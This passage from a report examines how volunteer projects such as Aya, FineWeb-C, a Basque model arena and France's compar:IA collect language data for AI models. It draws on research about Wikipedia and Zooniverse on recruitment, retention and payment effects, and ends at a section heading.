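Reviewers still missed problems in languages that had more volunteers. One contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, more than the average language has in total. Each item paired a passage of text with its continuation, instead of a request with an answer. That teaches a model to continue text, which a raw model already does. Singh and colleagues point out that starting each item with an instruction, such as a request to complete the passage, would have solved the problem. The contributor had evidently worked hard but misunderstood the task, which nobody had explained well enough to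 someone new to AI.

About halfway through, the team tried to improve quality by adding an Aya Score to the leaderboard, which until then had shown only points: two for an original pair and up to three for an edit. The score was based on how other annotators rated a person's work. Afterwards, people contributed more and, as expected, wrote longer answers, since the guidelines that came with the score asked them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Length is a poor measure of quality, though, as the correlation between an item's length and its approval rating was only 0.27 across the dataset.

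Aya annotators were active for five days on average, and most did the majority of their work soon after joining. Some left for reasons the organizers could not control. Burmese began with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew when civil war spread in Myanmar, and the coordinator for Armenian dropped out because of a conflict in Armenia. The organizers wanted to thank committed volunteers with gifts but could not get them to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

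Aya collected instructions rather than preferences. Its volunteers rated one another's work but did not choose between two model answers, so the dataset cannot be used to train a reward model in the usual way. A developer could pair each edited answer with its original and assume the edit is better, but both versions would be human writing, as in OpenAssistant, and the longer one would usually be labeled better.

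Instruction data is also the kind that Sainz and colleagues found easiest to replace in their Basque experiments, but the Basque instructions they used were machine translations of a model's output. They did not test what 3,000 pairs by native speakers would add, and they list human-written instructions among the things they want to try next.

The Aya dataset has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use it, including companies. It may be the best source of native instruction data for many of its languages. It gives developers a lot of Malagasy data to start from, but only a small amount of Zulu.

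### FineWeb-C

FineWeb-C required much less of each volunteer. Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing website, asked people to rate how educational passages from the web were and let them flag text that was garbled or in the wrong language. Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C* (2024) explains the purpose. Developers had improved English models by training them on the more educational pages, which they picked out with a classifier trained on an AI model's ratings. That approach might not work in other languages, so Hugging Face wanted ratings from people who could read those languages.

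The labels improve the ordinary text that a model learns from first, which made the most difference in Basque. They are not alignment data, because they don't show how a model should answer a request. A classifier trained on a thousand labels can sort as many pages as a developer's computing budget allows.

The project collected about 59% of its labels in roughly its first two weeks, in December 2024, when 321 people contributed 34,571 labels in 95 languages. By July 2025, when Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025) announced that the main effort was over, the totals had reached 58,185 labels, 465 people and 122 languages. If people kept labelling until the announcement, the rate fell from about 17,000 labels a week at the start to an average of about 840 over the next six and a half months.

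Fourteen contributors produced at least a third of the dataset. Each gave at least 1,000 labels, and the most active gave 4,614. The estimate of a third adds the known totals of the top three to a minimum of 1,000 for each of the other eleven. Another 368 people gave fewer than 100 labels each.

Most of the 122 languages received too few labels to be very useful. According to *fineweb c* (2025), an entry in a Danish government catalogue of language resources, a language joined the released dataset once it had 1,000 labels. Twelve had done so after the first two weeks. The dataset's download page, Data Is Better Together's *fineweb-c*, listed 28 language varieties in February 2025, and Data Is Better Together still listed 28 in May. Tigrinya was not among them but had 1,837 labels by July, so at least 29 languages, just under a quarter, reached the threshold. The others cannot have averaged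 more than about 250 labels each.

The 28 languages include Japanese, French and Hindi, which have plenty of other data, and Tatar and Assamese, which have much less. The list also includes five varieties of German: Swiss German, Bavarian, Palatine, Middle High German and Old High German. Nobody has spoken Old High German for nearly a thousand years, so many of the web pages that software classifies as Old High German are probably something else, and marking them as such is useful. Sindhi and all sub-Saharan African languages are missing. The list reflects what a few enthusiasts wanted to work on, so an organizer who needs Zulu labels would have to find Zulu speakers.

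### The Basque arena

Basque has fewer than a million speakers, but they took part in large numbers when someone recruited them. The public vote that Sainz and colleagues used to rank their models lasted 14 days and drew about 1,680 participants, who cast 12,890 votes. That is more than double the 5,000 comparisons that would make a respectable general-purpose set for one language.

Anyone who spoke Basque could join after registering their education and Basque proficiency. Most participants had a university degree and reported high or native proficiency. Each wrote a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and chose A, B or a tie twice, once for content and once for the quality of the Basque. If the two choices conflicted, participants were also asked which answer was better overall.

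Other arenas for smaller languages could also ask voters about content and language separately. Almost every current model writes fluent English, so a vote on English responses is mostly about content, but a model could get the facts right in Basque and still make grammatical errors. With only one vote, a developer could not tell whether voters disliked the information or the wording, which need different fixes.

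The votes also came from many people, who cast fewer than eight each on average. Using the earlier correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person, 12,890 votes spread evenly across those people would carry as much information as about 9,700 independent votes. The true figure is lower because some people voted far more than others.

Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity, which brought in more votes but also attracted users who clicked through as many comparisons as possible to win. The team looked for suspicious patterns, reviewed accounts by hand and banned the cheats it found. Someone who votes at random is hard to tell from an honest voter with unusual taste, so some bad votes probably remain.

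An arena also needs models for people to compare, and running them is expensive. The Basque team kept 19 models available on 11 high-end graphics processors, alongside two commercial models. Basque, Spanish and European public funds supported the research. A volunteer group without university backing could offer fewer models or rent access to existing ones, but it would need funding to run an event of this size.

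Sainz and colleagues released the requests, answers and votes as the first preference dataset in Basque, but did not train a model on it. Eighteen of the 21 models were versions of the same small Llama, many of them deliberately weak for the experiment. The votes are a good record of the mistakes those models made in Basque, but a stronger model will make fewer of them and may make different ones.

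### compar:IA

The Basque arena closed after two weeks. In France, the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate have run an arena called compar:IA since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had received more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. That is a little over 500 votes a day, compared with about 920 during the Basque event. A short campaign can evidently collect votes faster than a permanent service, though compar:IA has kept going for well over a year.

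Visitors need no account. They tick a box to agree that others may reuse the data, type a request and read two anonymous answers. They can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation, and then the site reveals which models they were using and estimates the electricity used. As of January 2026, the site offered no payments, badges or user rankings. People got free access to 104 models and found out which one they had preferred.

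Termignon and colleagues take the lack of rewards as a sign that the data reflects spontaneous interest, but this is only partly convincing because schools and universities use the site heavily. Science, technology and education are the most common subjects of requests. Pix, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Students whose course includes the site are volunteers only in a loose sense. Still, for a language supported by a school system, courses may be a better way to find contributors than any leaderboard.

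Because voters don't need accounts, nobody knows their ages, jobs, regions or level of French, so nobody can correct for groups that vote more than others. Some visitors may vote without reading both answers, and length and formatting can sway those who do read them. People also avoid asking about confidential work because the government may publish what they type. Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal information and removes the whole conversation if it finds any, which eliminates about 5% of the data.

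The most serious limit is legal. compar:IA publishes its data under the French state's open licence, Etalab 2.0, but answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. Each vote compares two answers, so one restricted answer makes the pair unusable for preference training.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Of the 104 models, 29 are proprietary and 75 are not. If the site picked two different models at random, the chance that neither was proprietary would be

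(75/104) × (74/103) ≈ 0.52

so about 48% of votes would involve at least one proprietary model, before counting the restricted open-weight ones. The real share depends on how often the site shows each model, and the selection has changed over time. Even so, "250,000 votes" and "250,000 comparisons that a developer can train on" are very different quantities. The restriction does not spoil the requests, which developers can put to their own models to obtain new answers. They would then need new votes.

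By early 2026, 778 users had asked for access to the data through Hugging Face. The team surveyed users in October 2025 and received 25 replies, of which eight (32%) mentioned training models. Twenty-five replies are too few to show how the other 750 or so use the data.

French has plenty of data compared with most languages, so compar:IA matters here mainly as a model that others could copy. About 89% of its material is in French. The code is open, and since November 2025 the team has been adapting the interface to other European languages, beginning with Danish. The team aims to collect tens of thousands of requests and votes in each language. As of February 2026, Danish had 1,240 requests, more than German (1,067) or Arabic (384) but a small fraction of the target. The expansion had started only about three months earlier, so it was too early to judge whether the Danish public would take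 part as the French public did.

Funding is less of a worry for compar:IA than it was for OpenAssistant. The site first relied on free computing credits from companies including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. It now pays for its own use of the models, so no single company can shut it down by withdrawing a donation, although the French government could still do so by withdrawing its support. The expansion currently depends on agreements between pairs of countries, and the team hopes to turn it into a shared resource that the participants govern together.

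### The five projects against the four conditions

None of the five meets all four conditions for a sustainable supply. The two that gathered enough votes on model answers did so in Basque and French, both of which Singh and colleagues list as high-resource. For Zulu and Sindhi, Aya has instruction data from one volunteer in each language. This is a start, but the data contains no preferences, and there was nobody else to edit it.

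Most of the projects did not try to meet the condition of continuity. FineWeb-C and the Basque arena were campaigns, which suit volunteers who have a few days to spare. A community could run a campaign every year on that year's models, but someone would have to organize it each time, and OpenAssistant's organizers gave up that work.

| Project | Enough judgments in the language | Competent checking | Continuing supply | Independence from one sponsor |
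|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Mostly English and Spanish; people ranked human-written replies | Several volunteers and moderators; some ChatGPT text probably remains | Closed in October 2023 | Several donors of computing, but one organizing team |
| Aya | No preference data; 79 to 14,597 instruction items per language | Peer review, which fails where a language has one volunteer | Eight months of collection | Led by Cohere's research arm |
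| FineWeb-C | No preference data; at least 29 of 122 languages reached 1,000 text labels | Volunteers could flag garbled or wrong-language text | Main effort over by July 2025 | Run by Hugging Face |
| Basque arena | Yes, with 12,890 votes | Self-reported language level; the team banned cheats | 14 days | One university team, with several public funders |
| compar:IA | Yes in French, though licences rule out training on many answers; 1,240 Danish requests by February 2026 | No way to check voters' knowledge of the language | Running since October 2024 | Depends on the French state; shared governance planned |

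## How many volunteers a language can find and how long they stay

A steady supply of judgments depends on how many speakers join a project, how long they stay and how much each one does. Researchers have measured all three in volunteer science and on Wikipedia, which have much older records than AI data projects do. In both, most people try the work once or twice, and a small group does most of it.

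### Why a few people do most of the work

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help researchers with small tasks, such as classifying galaxies in photographs or transcribing old ships' logbooks. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni analysed daily activity records from the first 180 days of seven projects that opened there in 2010. The projects attracted 100,386 users, who gave 129,540 hours in total, an average of about 77 minutes each. At $12 an hour, the typical wage of an American student research assistant, the work would have cost about $1.55 million.

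The most active 10% of users did 79% of the work on average, and between 71% and 88% in individual projects. The average user in this group did about 34 times as much as the average user outside it. Only 27% of users came back for a second day, and the other 73% contributed 15% of the work. The heavy contributors did more mainly because they put in more hours. They were also slightly faster, but generally not on their first day, so they probably gained their speed through practice.

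Small differences in how likely people are to return can produce this pattern. Suppose a volunteer has the same chance p of returning after every visit. The expected number of visits is

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

A volunteer with a 20% chance of returning after each visit makes 1.25 visits on average, and one with a 95% chance makes 20. Suppose 90 of every 100 newcomers are casual volunteers with the 20% chance, and the other ten are keen volunteers who have the 95% chance and do twice as much per visit. The keen ten then do 78% of the work, 27.5% of the newcomers return at least once, and those who never return do 14% of the work. All three figures are close to the Zooniverse averages, though other inputs could match them too.

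In this example, one keen volunteer contributes as much as 32 casual ones. An organizer gains more by finding keen people and giving them reasons to stay than by getting a few more judgments from everyone else. But relying on them is riskier in a small language. Planet Hunters, the largest of the seven projects, had 28,828 users and could easily lose a few of its keenest. If a Zulu project had 100 volunteers and the same distribution of work, ten people would do about four-fifths of it, and losing one of them would reduce the project's output by about 8%.

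### The rise and decline of Wikipedia's editors

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia (people who made at least five edits in a month) grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether this was because newcomers were making worse contributions or because they were being treated worse.

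The researchers sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and experienced editors judged whether each one had been trying to help. The editors could not see the dates, so they could not favour the early years. The share of well-meaning newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

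Halfaker and colleagues then estimated how a newcomer's first session affected the odds of staying, allowing for the year and the number of edits. Having an edit undone reduced a well-meaning newcomer's odds by about 39%. A message from another editor roughly doubled them, although this is partly because people who stay longer have more time to receive messages. How editors undid the work also seemed to matter. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejected edit, editors who had used Huggle, a program for reviewing edits at high speed, replied only 7% of the time, while those who had undone the edit by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010.

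The editors had good reason to be strict. Hill and Shaw (2020) report in *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* that damaging edits rose from about 5% of all edits in 2001–2004 to around 30% in 2007. They also doubt that Wikipedia simply ran out of topics or potential contributors. The Spanish and Hindi editions followed a similar path, even though they had far fewer articles than the English edition and only a small fraction of their speakers took part.

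Wikipedia might still have been a special case, or its editors might have left for Facebook. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill tested these explanations on Wikia, which hosts thousands of wikis, many about games and popular culture. They took the top 1% by number of editors, which was 769 wikis according to Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018). To compare wikis of different sizes, they divided each wiki's monthly count of active editors by the standard deviation of its monthly counts.

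The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. The wikis had started at different times, so a single outside event such as the rise of Facebook could not explain why they declined at similar ages. As on Wikipedia, newcomers were less likely to stay if somebody undid their first edits, and the effect was about as large. The sample consisted of successful wikis, which made an early rise almost certain but doesn't explain why later newcomers were less likely to stay. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions because they observed these communities rather than running experiments on them.

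More recent work by Hill's team found that new content on successful sites typically starts to decline after five to seven years (University of Washington, 2025). A language project is unlikely to reach that stage. Hill and Shaw note that many wikis never attract a second contributor. But the research on newcomers applies from the first week, because a project that collects judgments has to reject some of them, and a volunteer whose work disappears without explanation has little reason to come back.

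### Active editors by language

Wikipedia's user counts also give a rough idea of how many people will do unpaid written work in a language. The table shows how many registered users were active in each edition in December 2026. Users count as active if they took at least one action within 30 days, so these figures are not comparable with the 56,400 above. The speaker numbers are approximate.

| Language | Speakers | Active Wikipedia users | Active users per million speakers |
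|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | under 1 million | 1,105 | over 1,100 |
| Estonian | 1.1 million | 1,166 | about 1,060 |
| Hebrew | 9 million | 6,505 | about 720 |
| Breton | 200,000 | 125 | about 625 |
| Afrikaans | 7 million | 258 | about 37 |
| Waray (Philippines) | 3.6 million | 64 | about 18 |
| Somali | 18 million | 112 | about 6 |
| Hausa | over 50 million | 273 | under 6 |
| Zulu | over 10 million | 43 | under 5 |
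| Hindi | over 300 million | 818 | under 3 |
| Sindhi | over 30 million | 60 | under 2 |

Relative to its number of speakers, Basque has at least 250 times as many active users as Zulu. Even Zulu's count of 43 active users may be too high, because people who do maintenance across many editions are counted in each one they edit. The number of articles in an edition doesn't show how many volunteers it has. Waray has about 1.27 million articles, nearly a hundred times as many as Zulu, but automated programs wrote most of them.

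Internet access is one likely reason for the gaps. Editing takes a reliable connection and preferably a computer, and many Zulu speakers have only a phone and pay for data by the megabyte. Another likely reason is literacy in the language, since someone may speak Zulu at home all day but write almost everything in English. Schools have a lot to do with this. Many Basque children do most of their schooling in Basque, while most Zulu-speaking children switch to lessons in English after the first few years. Volunteers also need free time, and people with long commutes, several jobs or relatives to care for have less of it.

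Afrikaans and Zulu make a useful comparison because most speakers of both live in South Africa. Afrikaans has fewer speakers but six times as many active users. It has a long history as a language of universities and publishing, and its speakers are better off on average, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from schooling, money or free time.

Enthusiasm can make up for some of a language's disadvantages. Few Breton speakers learned to write the language at school, but Breton has over 100 times as many active users per speaker as Zulu. Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary, has 100 active users, more than Zulu and almost as many as Somali. Its speakers chose to learn it as a hobby, and they are mostly people with internet access and free time.

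Comparing two answers is easier than writing an encyclopedia article, so an arena should attract more people than Wikipedia does. The two-week Basque arena had about 1.5 participants for every user now active on Basque Wikipedia. At that ratio, a Zulu arena would attract about 65 people, who would cast about 500 votes if they matched the Basque average of just under eight each. That is enough to compare two models but only a tenth of a 5,000-comparison training set. One event in one language is a weak basis for a forecast, and a good radio campaign could easily draw more people. Still, an organizer should not assume that ten million speakers will supply thousands of volunteers.

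### A simple model of supply

Suppose n people join a project each month, a share r of those active in one month stays for the next, and each active person makes c judgments a month. After the project has run for a while, its active volunteers are this month's n recruits, the nr who remain from last month's, the nr² who remain from the month before, and so on. The total is n/(1 − r), so the steady monthly output is

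cn/(1 − r)

With illustrative values of n = 20, r = 0.5 and c = 50, the project has 40 active volunteers, who make 2,000 judgments a month. Collecting 10,000 comparisons, each judged by three people, requires 30,000 judgments, or 15 months at the steady rate. Starting with no volunteers adds a month, because only 20 people are active in the first month and 30 in the second.

The next table shows how many months and recruits the project needs to reach 30,000 judgments, starting from zero. Only one input changes at a time.

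| Inputs | Steady judgments per month | Months needed | People recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, r = 0.5, c = 50 | 2,000 | 16 | 320 |
| Recruitment doubles (n = 40) | 4,000 | 9 | 360 |
| Each person does twice as much (c = 100) | 4,000 | 9 | 180 |
| Retention rises to 0.75 | 4,000 | 11 | 220 |
| Retention rises to 0.9 | 10,000 | 9 | 180 |
| Recruitment falls to 5 a month | 500 | 61 | 305 |

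Around the starting values, a 10% increase in any of the three inputs raises steady output by about 10%. Retention matters most once it is above one half, because each further gain has a larger effect. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles output, and going from 0.75 to 0.9 multiplies it by two and a half. Recruitment can produce a single dataset just as quickly, but it uses up more people, and a small language will run out of willing newcomers long before it has tried every way to treat its existing volunteers better. The 320 recruits in the first row are more than seven times the number of active users on Zulu Wikipedia.

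The model gives everyone the same chance of staying, which the Zooniverse results contradict. Suppose that 18 of each month's 20 recruits have a 45% chance of staying for another month, and the other two have a 95% chance. The average is still 50%, but steady output rises from 2,000 to about 3,640 judgments because those two stay much longer than the rest. The increase takes years, and after two years the project would have only 28 of its eventual 40 long-term volunteers.

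A bigger problem is that 50 judgments a month is probably too optimistic. The average recruit in the first row stays for two months and makes 100 judgments. The Norwegian raters needed three to four minutes a pair for long answers, so 100 judgments would take five hours or more. The average Zooniverse user gave 77 minutes, enough for 19 to 26 judgments. With 20 such recruits a month, collecting 30,000 judgments would take roughly five to six and a half years. Old Weather, the logbook project, got more than three and a half hours from each user, which would cut the time to 21 to 29 months. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, since the Zooniverse records stop after 180 days and short answers are quicker to compare. Even so, an organizer should measure c in a small trial before promising a delivery date.

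### The paradox of reuse

The model treats recruitment as a fixed number, but recruitment depends on people finding the project. Wikipedia recruits many of its editors from its readers. When a search engine or chatbot uses Wikipedia's text to answer a question, the reader gets the answer without visiting the site or seeing the button that invites people to edit. In this "paradox of reuse", the more useful a volunteer site's work is to other services, the fewer visitors and new volunteers the site may get. If the site then declines, those services lose a source they depend on.

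Pham's *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* traces the worry to about 2015, when Google began showing answers taken from Wikipedia above its search results. Adding a clear link to the source largely fixed that problem. Early chatbots provided no links. Many now do, but people don't have to follow them.

The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 varies a lot by site. Pham cites an 8% decline in human visits to Wikipedia's pages and a drop of about 78% in a year in questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. Stack Overflow was especially exposed because programmers can ask a chatbot their questions instead of posting them. Pham also cites Pew research that links Google's AI summaries with fewer clicks on other sites. Fewer visits do not necessarily mean fewer future volunteers, since the readers who leave may never have contributed anyway.

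If recruitment fell in proportion to visits, an 8% drop would reduce the 2,000 judgments a month to 1,840, which a project could survive. A 78% drop would reduce them to 440, and collecting 30,000 judgments would take more than five and a half years.

Pham does not think people are contributing less overall. Someone who works through a problem with an AI coding tool may produce a more useful record than a forum post, but the record goes to the company that runs the tool. Other people benefit when the company trains a better model on it, as long as the company keeps access cheap. Something similar could happen with Zulu. A speaker who corrects a chatbot's grammar is doing the work a volunteer project needs, but the project never receives the correction.

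The arena compar:IA attracts visitors partly by offering free access to many models. If volunteers' judgments help make ordinary chatbots good at Zulu, Zulu speakers will have less reason to visit an arena. For now, many models' poor Zulu may help recruitment by giving people something to fix.

### Short campaigns and continuous collection

Projects tend to get their largest burst of work at the start. In the Zooniverse projects, people who joined in the first week made up 22% of users and contributed 33% of the hours. New users kept joining, but not fast enough to replace the work of those who left. Zooniverse announces each new project to its existing members, which probably makes the early peak higher than it would be on an independent site. Aya's volunteers also did most of their work early.

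Publicity can produce another burst of activity. Activity on Planet Hunters jumped about 120 days in, when *Time* magazine featured the project. Sauermann and Franzoni found that some jumps of this kind came mainly from new users, while others also included people who had stopped contributing. An email to former volunteers is therefore worth sending, especially as it costs almost nothing.

In the simple model, a campaign and a continuous project get the same number of judgments from each recruit. If 240 people join at once, they make 12,000 judgments in the first month, 6,000 in the second, and eventually 24,000 in all. If the same 240 people join at 20 a month, they also make 24,000, but over more than a year. A campaign suits a team that wants many judgments of the same set of models before newer ones replace them. It also needs servers and moderators for only a few weeks, whereas the cost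 of running them indefinitely helped to end OpenAssistant.

Continuous collection keeps the data current and lets keen volunteers carry on contributing after a campaign ends. These volunteers get faster with practice, and they can help newcomers and notice when something breaks. But somebody has to answer messages even in months when only a few people take part.

For a language like Zulu, the best arrangement is probably a short campaign each year, with a small group of regulars working in between. Ten regulars who each made 50 judgments a month would produce 6,000 a year, as many as about 780 people would make at the Basque arena's average. The campaign would then mainly serve to find the next few regulars, and the organizers could judge it by how many people were still contributing three months later.

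## Why people contribute and what payment changes

A Zulu speaker who wants a better chatbot can get one without giving up an evening if other speakers compare its answers, and if nobody else does, her own fifty judgments will be too few to matter. Every speaker can reason this way. *Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of supplying the goods its members share.

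The sociologist Andreas Diekmann captured the problem in a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n players can do a job at a cost c. If at least one of them does it, all of them get a benefit b. Volunteering is worth b − c for certain, while doing nothing is worth b unless everyone else does nothing too. If q is the chance that any one player does nothing, the two choices are equally attractive when

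b − c = b(1 − q^(n − 1))

q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

Suppose the effort of doing the job offsets a tenth of the benefit each player gets from having it done. With ten players, each volunteers 23% of the time, for an average of 2.3 volunteers per game. With ten million players, each volunteers about once in 4.3 million games, and the average is still 2.3. A dataset is harder to supply because it requires thousands of judgments, rather than the single volunteer required in the game.

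Real projects attract far more people than the game predicts, because contributors get things that free riders miss, such as enjoyment. *What Motivates Wikipedians?* (Nov, 2007) surveyed 151 editors of English Wikipedia, who gave fun and a belief in free information as their main reasons for editing. Editors who had more fun also contributed more, but those with stronger beliefs did not. Pride in a language may work like such beliefs, bringing people to a first event but not keeping them involved.

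Pride often comes with a wish for a tool that works. Techweez's *West Africa's Twi language is Mozilla's 100th language in the Common Voice* (2022) quotes Daniel, an organizer who had never come across Twi in voice technology and wanted to help create its first speech recognition system. Wanting the tool isn't enough to overcome free riding, since people can use it once it exists whether or not they contributed. An arena has an advantage here because visitors can use the models straight away.

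Other volunteers want to learn how AI works or to build a reputation that helps them find a job. Translators without Borders' *Community recognition program* offers confirmation of volunteer work at 5,000 points, a reference letter at 15,000 and a recommendation on a site such as LinkedIn at 30,000. A student with no work experience may value the letter more than a few dollars.

Several motives for volunteering are weaker when the task is producing preference data. A Telugu speaker who contributed a poem to Aya could show it to her family, but she is unlikely to show them which of two answers to a tax question she preferred. Organizers may have to supply the recognition and company that the task lacks, or pay contributors.

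### When payment backfires

Payment can reduce the amount of work people do. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) demonstrated this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* with 180 Israeli teenagers who collected money for charity door to door in pairs. All the pairs heard a speech about the importance of the work. Thirty pairs were unpaid, 30 were promised 1% of what they collected, and 30 were promised 10%. The researchers paid these shares from their own funds. The unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for the 1% group and 219 for the 10% group.

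The unpaid pairs collected 55% more than the pairs on the low commission. They also collected 9% more than the pairs on the high commission, but with only 30 pairs in each group, that difference could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 160 university students answered 50 test questions for a fixed fee. Students offered nothing more got 28 right on average. Those also offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, while those offered one or three shekels averaged between 34 and 35.

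A project that offers a few cents for each comparison risks repeating the result with the small reward. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Gneezy and Rustichini's summary of earlier research, in which payment reduced people's interest in an enjoyable task only when it depended on their performance. On this evidence, a flat allowance for attending an event, or free mobile data, should be safer than payment per judgment.

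Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer an explanation based on reputation. People help partly because they care about the cause, partly for any reward, and partly to be seen as generous by others and by themselves. Payment makes it harder to be seen as generous, because an onlooker can no longer tell a generous person from one who came for the money.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce the pattern that Gneezy and Rustichini found. Suppose a volunteer values the time and effort of an evening of judging at $5. Helping Zulu is worth $3 to her, and her reputation for helping is worth another $4, so she comes out $2 ahead. A payment of $1 makes people doubt her motives and halves the value of her reputation, leaving her only $1 ahead. A payment of $6 leaves her $4 ahead, even if it destroys her reputation. Her neighbour, whose contributions nobody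 would notice, gets only the $3 of satisfaction. He stays at home if the work is unpaid and joins for any payment above $2.

So crowding out should be strong where a few respected people do the work in public, and weak where contributors are anonymous, as on compar:IA, or where the work is so dull that hardly anyone would do it unpaid. In an earlier paper, *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), Bénabou and Tirole point out that people can take an offer of money as a sign that a task is unpleasant, since whoever offers it presumably knows the task.

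Paying one person might also discourage the others. *crowding out of intrinsic motivations* (2006), a blog post about cash bounties for work on the free desktop software GNOME, found no research on this. Anecdotally, programmers did not seem to mind colleagues having full-time jobs on the software, though bounties might be different. By the same logic, a salaried coordinator is less likely to annoy Zulu volunteers than a scheme that pays only some of them for each judgment.

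### Awards on Wikipedia

Thanking volunteers costs less than paying them, and researchers have tested its effect on Wikipedia editors. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, randomly picked 200 editors from the most productive 1% on the English edition who had never received a barnstar, an award that any editor can give another. They gave barnstars to half of them. Over the next 90 days, the editors with awards did 60% more work than the others.

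If the most active tenth of a language project's volunteers do 79% of the work, as on Zooniverse, a 60% increase in their output would raise the total by 47%. This is an optimistic estimate based on one experiment, and it relies on people who are already committed. In *No Praise without Effort*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2014) gave awards to editors with a wider range of activity levels, and only the highly productive ones did more work.

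Gallus (2017) found that awards can help keep newcomers. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, she worked with the German-language Wikipedia and chose recipients at random from about 4,000 promising new editors. Each recipient got a picture of an edelweiss on their user page and their name on a public list. The award raised the share of editors still active the following month by about 20%, and a smaller effect lasted for a year.

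The supply model assumes 20 recruits a month and that half of the active volunteers stay on each month, so a 20% improvement would raise retention from 0.5 to 0.6. If this happened only in each person's first month, steady output would increase from 2,000 judgments a month to 2,200. If it happened every month, output would reach 2,500. Either gain would be worthwhile, since the award is only a picture of a flower. However, the recipients in Gallus's study had already chosen to edit, and an award doesn't help someone who can't afford an internet connection.

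### Common Voice across languages

Common Voice is a Mozilla website where volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. It produces speech data rather than alignment data, but it has given volunteers in hundreds of languages much the same tasks since 2017, so it is the best place to compare how well communities mobilize.

Most people contribute very little. Techweez reported more than 400,000 volunteers and expected the next release to exceed 23,000 hours, an average of about three and a half minutes each. The number of hours also varies widely between languages. In early 2024 Catalan had more than 2,500 hours, about as much as English, while Hausa had only about a dozen, despite having several times as many speakers as Catalan.

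Volunteers started the Catalan collection on Common Voice. Softcatalà, an association that has translated software into Catalan since the 1990s, promoted the project along with other local groups. The Catalan government then made the recordings part of AINA, a publicly funded project to develop language technology with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. A publicity campaign in 2022 encouraged the public to record their voices, and the number of recorded hours rose sharply. The government paid for the publicity and the engineers, but people still recorded for free.

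*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, has over 1,183 validated hours on the site. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company named after the country's monthly day of community work, organized much of the recording. With support from Mozilla and the German development agency GIZ, it held events where students and others recorded together, so they did not have to work alone or find their own internet connection.

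It is impossible to say how much of this success came from money. Catalan has a regional government that promotes it, and nearly everyone in Rwanda speaks Kinyarwanda, whereas Hausa speakers live in several countries where Hausa competes with other languages. But in both successful cases, a person or organization with a budget was responsible for getting people to record.

Twi started with much less. Daniel asked family, friends and other Ghanaians abroad to help, and the community gathered over 40,000 sentences, which still had to be recorded. In the Kenyan pilot that Wanzare and colleagues describe, one validated hour of speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences. At that rate, reading each Twi sentence once would produce 40 to 50 hours. Similar local efforts continue elsewhere in Ghana. Planet Wikimedia's *Building Voice AI for Dagbani* (2026) describes a workshop that the Dagbani Wikimedians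 User Group held in Tamale in February 2026 to train people to annotate sentences on Common Voice.

### Duolingo and Masakhane move to paid work

Volunteers also built most of the early courses on Duolingo, the language-learning app, including those in Irish and Welsh. They worked through the company's Incubator programme, which opened in 2013. Many wanted more people to learn a language they loved, and the app could reach more learners than any evening class. In March 2021, four months before it went public, Duolingo ended the programme and announced about $4 million in awards for past contributors. It wanted its own staff and contractors to develop the courses to a more consistent standard.

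The awards recognized that the volunteers' work was valuable. Because they came as a surprise, they could not have weakened anyone's motivation during the work. But contributors had no more control over the courses than before, and in 2023 Duolingo paused development of the Welsh course to concentrate on languages with more demand. A company that pays for better quality in a small language may still decide that further work on it isn't worth the expense.

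Masakhane began in 2019 as a network of African researchers and language enthusiasts who met online, taught one another and shared the work. For *MasakhaNER* (2021), a dataset of text in ten African languages with the names of people, places and organizations labeled, annotators worked without pay and became co-authors. Authorship is a good reward for someone who wants a career in research, but less so for a market trader who speaks excellent Hausa. A project with a thousand judges also cannot easily offer authorship to all of them.

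Grants later let Masakhane researchers pay annotators, as they did for *AfriGuard*. The Masakhane African Languages Hub also grew out of the network. According to iAfrica, the hub is based in Kenya and aims to bring useful AI tools to a billion Africans by 2029. In May 2026 it joined large funders in offering grants to others. The network's volunteers had built the contacts and expertise that made the hub a credible partner, so volunteering was partly a route to paid work.

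### Is it fair to ask for free labour?

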